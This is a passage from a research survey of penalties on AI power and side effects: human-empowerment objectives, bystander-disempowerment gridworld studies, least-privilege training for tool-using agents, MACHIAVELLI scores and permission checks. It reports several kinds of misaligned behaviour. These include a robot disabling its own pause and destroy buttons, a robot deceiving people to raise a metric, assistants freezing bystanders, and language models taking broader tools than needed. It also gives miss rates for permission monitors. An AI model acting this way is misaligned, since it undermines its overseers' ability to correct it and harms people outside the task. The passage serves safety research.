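3. Calculate V(g), the person's chance of reaching goal g if they act that way and the robot follows its own policy.
4. Combine the results: power = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ.

Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2 in their measure of power, so that reliable control counts for more than uncertain control. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power.

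Suppose a robot can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons for choosing between them. If the buttons have labels and the person never presses the wrong one, they can reach either goal with certainty, which gives them log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Without labels, the person has to guess and reaches whichever goal they have in mind half the time, which gives log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. That is worse than a robot that always does A, which gives 0 bits. Empowerment would be 1 bit with or without labels, because the button determines the outcome either way.

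Human power therefore gives the robot a reason to label its buttons, and more generally to commit in advance to how it will respond. To strengthen this incentive, Heitzig and Potham assume that people plan for the worst action the robot has not ruled out. The measure also discourages long menus, because people who make mistakes choose less reliably from them. In a simple model, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how reliably a person picks the right option. At β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19.

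The only learning experiment used a small gridworld in which a locked door separated a person from their goal. The robot did not know the goal, and every open square counted as a possible one. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that a robot trained on this objective can help a person without guessing what they want. The grid contained only one person, so the experiment could not test how the robot treats people whose interests conflict.

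### Adding up people's power

For a group, the robot's reward at each moment is

U = −(Σ 2^(−ξW))^η

The sum runs over people, and W is each person's power in bits. A positive ξ gives more weight to people who have little power, and an η above 1 discourages large swings in power over time. The robot tries to increase the discounted total of U "softly", which means that it chooses better actions more often instead of always choosing the best, in case the measure leaves out something important.

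Suppose a user has 3 bits of power and a bystander has 1. An action would give the user 2 more bits and take away the bystander's only bit. With ξ = 1, the sum in the formula rises from 0.63 to 1.03, so U falls. Adding up the bits would instead favour the action, because the total rises from 4 to 5. Under the formula, no gain for the user could make up for the bystander's loss.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives closely related formulas from axioms instead of choosing them one by one. One axiom requires total power to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, as long as the weaker person doesn't overtake the stronger. Another requires that adding an all-powerful person to the group change nothing. The paper has no experiments.

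Suppose everyone has one bit of power. Gains to k others can never justify taking one person's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. At ξ = 1, this protects a person against only one other. The robot could still take someone's last bit to leave two others with more than two bits each. Protecting one person against a thousand others requires a ξ of about 10, and against eight billion, about 33. A designer who wants to protect individuals therefore has to choose ξ according to the size of the population.

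### Helping one person at another's expense

Many assistants work for one user, and their designers may leave everyone else out of the objective. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects a bystander. They generated five-by-five grids with walls, movable boxes, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each head for a goal, which reappears elsewhere once they reach it. An assistant moves the boxes. The researchers trained it either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal.

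They measured how much information the bystander's actions carry about its position three steps later. This is simpler than full empowerment, which also takes the maximum over ways of choosing actions. They added it up over an episode and compared the total with the total when the assistant acts at random. They counted the bystander as *disempowered* if the total was lower with the trained assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened, with 100 layouts for each row.

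| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Pursues user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives could be due to chance in the first two rows, but it is too large for that in the last two. The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the disempowerment depends on what the assistant is trained to do as well as on the space. A more capable assistant was not always worse for the bystander.

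Yang and colleagues suggest that the 96% arises because an assistant that pursues the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, and can stop them by freezing the bystander. The other assistant already assumes that the bystander moves at random when it measures the user's empowerment, so it has less reason to intervene.

In some layouts, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never released it because the user's goal never appeared there.

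The trapped bystander counts as disempowered because an assistant moving boxes at random might have let it out. Compared with doing nothing, the trained assistant did not reduce the bystander's options. The percentages therefore combine harm and failure to help, two things a designer may want to treat differently. They also do not estimate how often assistants disempower people in ordinary settings, because the program that generated the layouts was designed to put boxes around the user. During the three steps used to estimate empowerment, all the agents moved at random, so the measure captures how the boxes confine the bystander better than how the trained assistant would react to the bystander's next move.

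### Whose options count

One remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. Giving both people's empowerment equal weight increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned less.

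A designer who leaves someone out effectively gives that person a weight of zero. Including everyone may make the assistant less useful to its user, and Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. They add that the assistant would need to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

The mopping robot's designer would have to decide whether to count only the person who ordered the mopping, or also the staff who use the servers and the visitors who use the corridor. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the most weight to whoever has the least power, but the designer still decides who is included in the sum.

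Their 2026 paper also suggests using human power as a constraint. The robot would serve its current user, but only through actions that are not expected to reduce everyone's combined long-term power below its present level. This avoids weighing the user's task against human power at every step. But some individuals could still lose power if others gained enough, and in some situations no action might be permitted.

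### What the designer now has to model

These measures imagine different behaviour from AUP and compare it with different things.

| Measure | Whose ability | Behaviour it assumes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | The agent's | Best policy for each auxiliary reward | A no-op |
| Others' returns (Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues) | Other agents' | Policies they already have | Nothing, or the starting state |
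| Human power (Heitzig and Potham) | Each person's | Imperfect pursuit of each possible goal | Nothing |
| Bystander's empowerment (Yang and colleagues) | One bystander's | Random movement for three steps | A random assistant |

The change removes one way of avoiding the penalty, because an agent that blocks its own move south does not change other people's options. A subagent standing in a doorway blocks people just as the agent would, and the measure counts this if the world model predicts it.

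To protect people's options, the designer has to model what people can do, what they know and how they choose. If the model assumes that people understand unlabelled buttons, the robot has no reason to label them. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, which they compare to wishful thinking. The list of goals also affects how much weight each goal gets, since fifty variations of one goal count for far more than a single version of another. Their 2026 paper suggests avoiding this by making every possible state a goal.

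The robot may also raise measured power by deceiving people. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people choose whether to cooperate. If both have correct beliefs about each other, only one cooperates. That person reaches their goal a third of the time, while the other always reaches theirs. If the robot convinces each of them that the other will not cooperate, both cooperate, and each succeeds three quarters of the time. The formula scores the deception higher because it helps the worse-off person. Heitzig and Potham suggest also penalising the gap between what people believe about each other and what they actually do.

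Rewarding a robot for the level of people's power, with no baseline, also gives it a reason to stop them from using up their own options. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. When the person has about a hundred other goals within reach and the discount factor is 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at each step is below about one in a million. Few people would object to the robot withholding the pill, but the same reasoning could lead it to prevent a less drastic choice that someone has good reasons to make.

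### The agent's own power

None of these methods penalises the agent for becoming more powerful. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not treat greater power as a danger in itself. They worry more that someone could set a caring coefficient to make the agent harm others, and they recommend testing the finished policy in varied simulations. Yang and colleagues suggest that with the right objective, a more capable assistant can help its user while doing less unintended harm. Their results support this, since the assistant with the most abilities, including the ability to freeze the bystander, had the lowest rate of disempowerment, 27%.

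In a 2025 example, a robot opens a series of boxes containing switches, each of which controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because passing on switches that nobody can use would delay opening the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than the person it is helping. Heitzig and Potham reply in their 2026 paper that it is debatable whether such a robot is a problem if human power rises along with its own.

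The same objective affects whether a robot lets people shut it down. The 2026 paper analyses a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most settings, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. If people depend on it heavily or are likely to pause it often, it disables the pause button as well.

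The reply about the switches assumes that the robot will keep pursuing human power. An availability penalty is meant for cases where the designer can't rely on that. As a partial safeguard, Heitzig and Potham suggest including in the world model a small chance that the robot breaks down or becomes corrupted and starts working against people. This should give the robot a reason not to collect switches that a corrupted version could misuse, but they have not tested the idea.

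Human power depends on what people could do, but it is calculated by assuming that the bucket robot will follow its actual policy. If the model predicts that the robot will never spill, carrying the bucket right past the servers leaves everyone's options intact, so the robot has no reason to take the long route. For the robot's conduct, the measure therefore works like an execution penalty and also relies on an accurate forecast. A designer who doubts that forecast still needs to limit what the robot could do.

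## Language-model agents with tools and permissions

A *language-model agent* is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a command line, a database or an email account. What it could do depends largely on the permissions that come with its tools and passwords, which determine what it can read, change or delete.

Suppose a company asks such an agent to count yesterday's orders. The agent needs only a password that lets it read the orders table. If it also holds an administrator's password, it could delete every customer record. Holding that second password makes the deletion available to the agent, even if the agent never executes it.

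Computer security has an old principle for such cases, called *least privilege*. As Tu and Tu (2026) explain in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, it requires a process to use only the authority it needs for its present function. This wording restricts only the use of authority, so an agent could comply fully while holding a password it doesn't need, provided it never uses it.

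### What a transcript records

When designers train these agents by reinforcement learning, they usually score a transcript of each attempt at a task, including the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. If two agents count the orders with the same query, their transcripts are identical even if only one holds the administrator's password, so they earn the same reward. Designers who score agents this way therefore normally penalise them only for what the transcript shows they did. This is an inference from how designers calculate the reward, not a published finding.

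The designer knows which passwords the agent holds and could lower its score for holding the one it doesn't need. But a fixed deduction would have no effect with a common type of training algorithm that compares the scores of several attempts at the same task. Tu and Tu, for example, sample eight attempts at each task. If one attempt scores 0.8 and another 0.3, taking 0.2 from both leaves the difference at 0.5. The deduction affects training only if the attempts end with different access because the agent gained or gave up some along the way.

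A real availability penalty would also have to estimate what the password makes possible. Under AUP, the designer would choose a goal, such as deleting the customer records, and estimate how well the agent could achieve it with and without the password. The designer can't estimate this from ordinary transcripts, because the agent wasn't trying to delete anything. Instead, the designer could copy the database into an isolated environment, tell the agent to delete the records, and run it with each set of permissions. If the agent succeeded in 80% of runs with the administrator's password and 5% with the read-only one, the administrator's password would add 0.75 to its estimated ability to delete the records.

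Those figures are invented, and the studies discussed here do not set penalties this way. The 80% would be only a lower limit on the agent's ability, since a better prompt or more training might raise it. The designer would also need separate estimates for other goals, such as copying the records or locking out the staff.

### Charging for the act of gaining access

An agent usually gains access through a recorded action, such as requesting a password, opening a file that contains one, or running a command that gives it administrator rights. Penalising that action is much easier than estimating everything the agent could do afterwards. Penalising the agent at every step for having an ability also gives it a reason to use up or destroy what it has gained, and a single penalty for gaining access avoids this problem.

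Penalising an agent for acquiring access seems to be a workable substitute for penalising it for what it could do, when the agent starts with little access and has to do something visible to get more. An agent that holds the administrator's password from the start never takes the step that triggers the penalty. If the password turns up in a file the agent has to read for its task, or if another agent holds it and accepts requests, the transcript may contain no obvious act of acquisition. The designer also has to know what access the task requires, or the penalty will discourage necessary access. Once the agent has been penalised for gaining access, that penalty does not deter it from deleting records, so the designer still needs to penalise misuse itself.

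Tu and Tu trained a model with a related penalty, which charges for authority that the agent uses or tries to use beyond what its task needs. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading sensitive data, having wide effects, and making changes that persist. A program scores the action before it runs and again from its observed effects, and keeps the higher score. The researchers also set the level of each kind of authority that is sufficient for the task. For each kind,

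excess = max(highest level reached − sufficient level, 0)

If counting orders requires no changes to the data, and the agent makes a change with a score of 0.6, the excess is 0.6. If a task requires that same change, the excess is zero.

The reward penalises an attempt even when the environment blocks it. Completing the task adds 0.60 and gathering enough evidence adds up to 0.20, while a blocked action subtracts 0.75 times its severity. A blocked action with a severity of 1 would therefore cancel almost all of the 0.80 an agent could earn for completing the task and gathering evidence. Under these rules, an agent that opened a password file without needing to would be penalised for reading sensitive data, but an agent given the same password at the start would not.

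### Agents that take more than they need

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how readily language models choose powerful tools. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios offers three tools with narrow permissions and three with broader ones. Any of the six can complete the task, but the narrow tools may return temporary errors, such as a failed connection. The agent has five turns, and the researchers count the scenarios in which it uses a broader tool before trying all three narrow ones.

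Six of the eleven models chose a broader tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made this much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13 others, and after trying two in 35.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its unnecessary use of broader tools. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety-training method to two models. In one, a score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but unnecessary use of broader tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. In the other, unnecessary use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Recognising a harmful request is apparently a different skill from choosing the narrower of two permitted tools.

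Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, found similar behaviour in ten models working with email, online shopping and files. In one test, the model had to choose a *skill*, a written procedure with a stated scope, from a library of twenty. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4, and the models failed mostly by choosing a skill with more authority than necessary. In a second test, the model received a skill and had to choose tools that stayed within its scope. The lowest failure rate was 45.2%, and GPT-5.5 failed 62.5% of the time, including 14.6% in which it gave no usable answer.

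The second test overstates how often models choose more powerful tools, because it counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even one that gives no extra authority. Li and colleagues also did not tell the models to prefer narrow permissions, and they designed many requests to make a broader tool look more convenient. The results show that models often fail to restrain themselves without being told to, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

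Training with penalties can make an agent less likely to use broader tools than it needs. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B first on examples of careful tool choice and then with a reward that was highest when the model succeeded with narrow tools. The reward allowed for a broader tool after several narrow ones had failed, and the penalty was largest when the model had tried none. Unnecessary use of broader tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, while the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics and tool selection hardly changed.

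Tu and Tu trained a four-billion-parameter model on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. The share of attempts that succeeded but used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, while the share that succeeded without it rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. Most of that rise must come from the model completing more tasks, because excess authority was rare to begin with. These figures come from the best of three training runs. In a smaller comparison, that run scored 97.6% and the other two about 86%.

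The improvement did not automatically carry over to Yang and colleagues' scenarios. The table shows how often each version of Tu and Tu's model used a broader tool than necessary in those scenarios.

| Version of the model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| After the 1,500 tasks | 45.0% | 37.9% |
| After 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on these scenarios | 38.1% | 26.7% |

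The first round of training had no measurable effect unless the prompt also asked for restraint. The model may have learned which commands to avoid in its training environment rather than a general preference for limited access, a risk with any reward meant to instil a goal.

### Gaining power and doing harm

These tests count the use of excess authority, whether or not it leads to damage. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventures, scores the two separately. In each scene, the agent chooses from a list of actions, and annotations record what the choice does. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe three kinds of score:

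- *Power* adds up the agent's physical power, money, social influence and influence on other characters' well-being.
- *Disutility* counts the scenes in which the agent's actions reduce other characters' well-being.
- *Violations* count actions such as killing, stealing and deception.

Power and violations are scored separately, so an agent raises only its power score if it gains a fortune honestly, and only its violations if it lies without gaining anything. The two scores still overlap, because the power score includes influence on other people's well-being. The power score is also based on scenes the agent actually reached, so it measures the power the agent gained but not what it could have done with that power.

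Mujtaba and colleagues compared several agents on ten of the games. The first used reinforcement learning to maximise points. The second also had an "artificial conscience", which lowered the estimated value of an action during training if a classifier predicted harm or power-seeking. Two others were language models, one of which was prompted to behave ethically. The last row of the table shows agents whose actions were chosen by classifiers without regard to points. Each avoided a single type of power or harm, and the row gives average scores within each category. Points are a percentage of those available, and the other scores are scaled so that an agent acting at random gets 100.

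| Agent | Points | Power | Disutility | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 164 | 177 | 162 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 101 | 98 | 104 |
| Language model with ethical prompt | 12.4 | 99 | 101 | 97 |
| Classifiers choose the action | 11.9 | 88 | 96 | 95 |

The artificial conscience reduced power and violations by about 35% each, and points by only 7%. But it penalised power, disutility and violations together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of penalising power. The ethical prompt reduced violations a little and left power almost unchanged. That result is weak evidence about capable agents, because the language model was the small LLaMA 2 7B, which earned barely more points than random play.

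Among the agents that avoided one attribute at a time, power-seeking tended to rise and fall with killing, physical harm and stealing, and to move in the opposite direction from deception and spying. Mujtaba and colleagues think this is because the games often offer a milder wrong, such as a lie, as the alternative to violence. At least in these games, penalising only power could therefore produce an agent that lies more.

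*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* used two MACHIAVELLI games to test its variation on AUP. The penalty for action a in state s is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

where a₀ is a baseline action and q_i is the score from the i-th evaluator. This is AUP's formula without the scaling, except that any evaluator's score can take the place of attainable utility. In the games, five language models scored each action out of ten, each for a different concern, such as preventing harm, honesty or fairness. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations. If the honesty evaluator gives the baseline 9 and a lie 2, it adds 7 to the penalty for the lie.

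None of those evaluators estimates what the agent could do next, so the agent could raise an army without penalty if they all gave that action the same score as the baseline. A designer could add an evaluator that estimates how much access or power an action would bring, but the penalty would then be only as accurate as that estimate.

With the 10% target for avoidable violations described earlier, the penalty reduced the agent's reward. With a target of 15% in the same game, the agent committed such violations in 12.7% of steps and earned an average reward of 55.5, slightly more than without a penalty. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward fell to 39.5. Another language model identified the violations, so the rates also depend on its judgement.

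### Estimating influence from behaviour

A more direct attempt to measure what language-model agents can influence comes from Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Their measure, *effective empowerment*, is the average over the agent's runs of

log₂ [P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s)]

Here s is the current state, a is the agent's action, and s* is the state a random number of steps later. The ratio measures how much more likely the action made that later state. If an agent is equally likely to click either of two links that lead to separate parts of a website, its choice doubles the probability of reaching the part it ends up in, which gives one bit.

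Song and colleagues estimate the ratio from recorded text. They convert each observation and action into a list of numbers, then train a neural network to recognise which later observation belongs to the same run. The network scores each later observation twice, once using the current observation alone and once using the observation and action together. The difference between the two scores approximates the logarithm of the ratio. The method compares meanings instead of exact wording, so it can treat two descriptions of the same state as similar. In two small games where the correct values could be calculated directly, the estimates for individual states correlated with those values at 0.80 to 0.94.

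They then tested four models on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. In three of its four areas, models with higher empowerment also earned more task reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. In the fourth, online shopping, there was no such correlation, possibly because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices. Across all four areas, the correlation was only 0.39. Influence that is irrelevant to the task can also raise estimated empowerment. Qwen2.5-32B left the simulated copy of Reddit for external websites in about 40% of its runs there, which increased its estimated empowerment without helping it with its tasks.

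The experiment closest to the administrator's password removed the automatic login from an online shop's management pages, so the agent had to fetch a username and password from another page and enter them. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the negative score partly reflects estimation error. The method thus identified a gain in access without anyone labelling logins as important, although the agent needed this access for its task.

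Effective empowerment could help a designer find the acts of acquisition that deserve a penalty, but it doesn't measure unused access, because it uses the agent's actual policy instead of a maximum over ways of choosing actions. If the agent that counts orders always runs the same read-only query, its choice of action gives no information about the future. Its effective empowerment at that step is therefore zero, and a penalty on this measure would not penalise it for holding the administrator's password.

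### Withholding the permission

If an agent never receives the administrator's password and has no other way to get administrator rights, it can't misuse them, whatever it learned in training. Withholding the password is the software counterpart of the shield that removes an action. In Yang and colleagues' scenarios, where a narrow tool is always sufficient, removing the broader tools would eliminate their unnecessary use but lead to some extra retries. The best of the models they trained to avoid those tools still used one unnecessarily in 18.9% of scenarios.

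Tu and Tu note that a task may legitimately require an agent to write data, run code or use an external service, and an agent without those permissions cannot finish it. Deciding on the permissions beforehand is also difficult. According to Tu and Tu, leading models asked to do this in a benchmark called AuthBench both withheld access that tasks needed and granted access the tasks did not need.

There is little direct evidence on how much reward an agent loses when access is withheld, but the MACHIAVELLI experiment in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* gives a rough idea. An agent that always had to take the action with the fewest violations committed no avoidable ones and earned a reward of 35.0, about a third less than the unpenalised agent's 54.0. The penalty with the 15% target preserved the full reward but left more than half of the violations. Confining an agent to one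 action per scene is far stricter than withholding one password, so withholding the password should usually reduce the reward by less.

A designer can also withhold permission until the agent asks for it, and let a person or another program decide. These checks are imperfect too. Tu and Tu report that users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted about 93% of its permission requests, which may mean that most were harmless or that people had stopped reading them. Anthropic then introduced an automatic check, and reported that it missed 17% of 52 actions that went further than they should have. Tu and Tu also cite an outside test in which the check missed as many as 81% of such actions and did not cover 36.8% of actions at all. Such a check judges single actions and leaves the agent's access in place, so the agent can still carry out whatever the check misses.

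A penalty can make such checks more useful by reducing needless requests. Suppose 10 of every 100 tasks require the administrator's password. If the password is permanently withheld, the agent can't complete those ten tasks. If the agent can request it for one task at a time, but also requests it needlessly in 40 others, someone has to examine 50 requests to find the ten good ones. Training that cut the needless requests to ten would leave 20 to examine. Tu and Tu similarly recommend combining training with an external control, because training can reduce how often an agent asks for authority it does not need, but only an external control can enforce the limit when it asks anyway.
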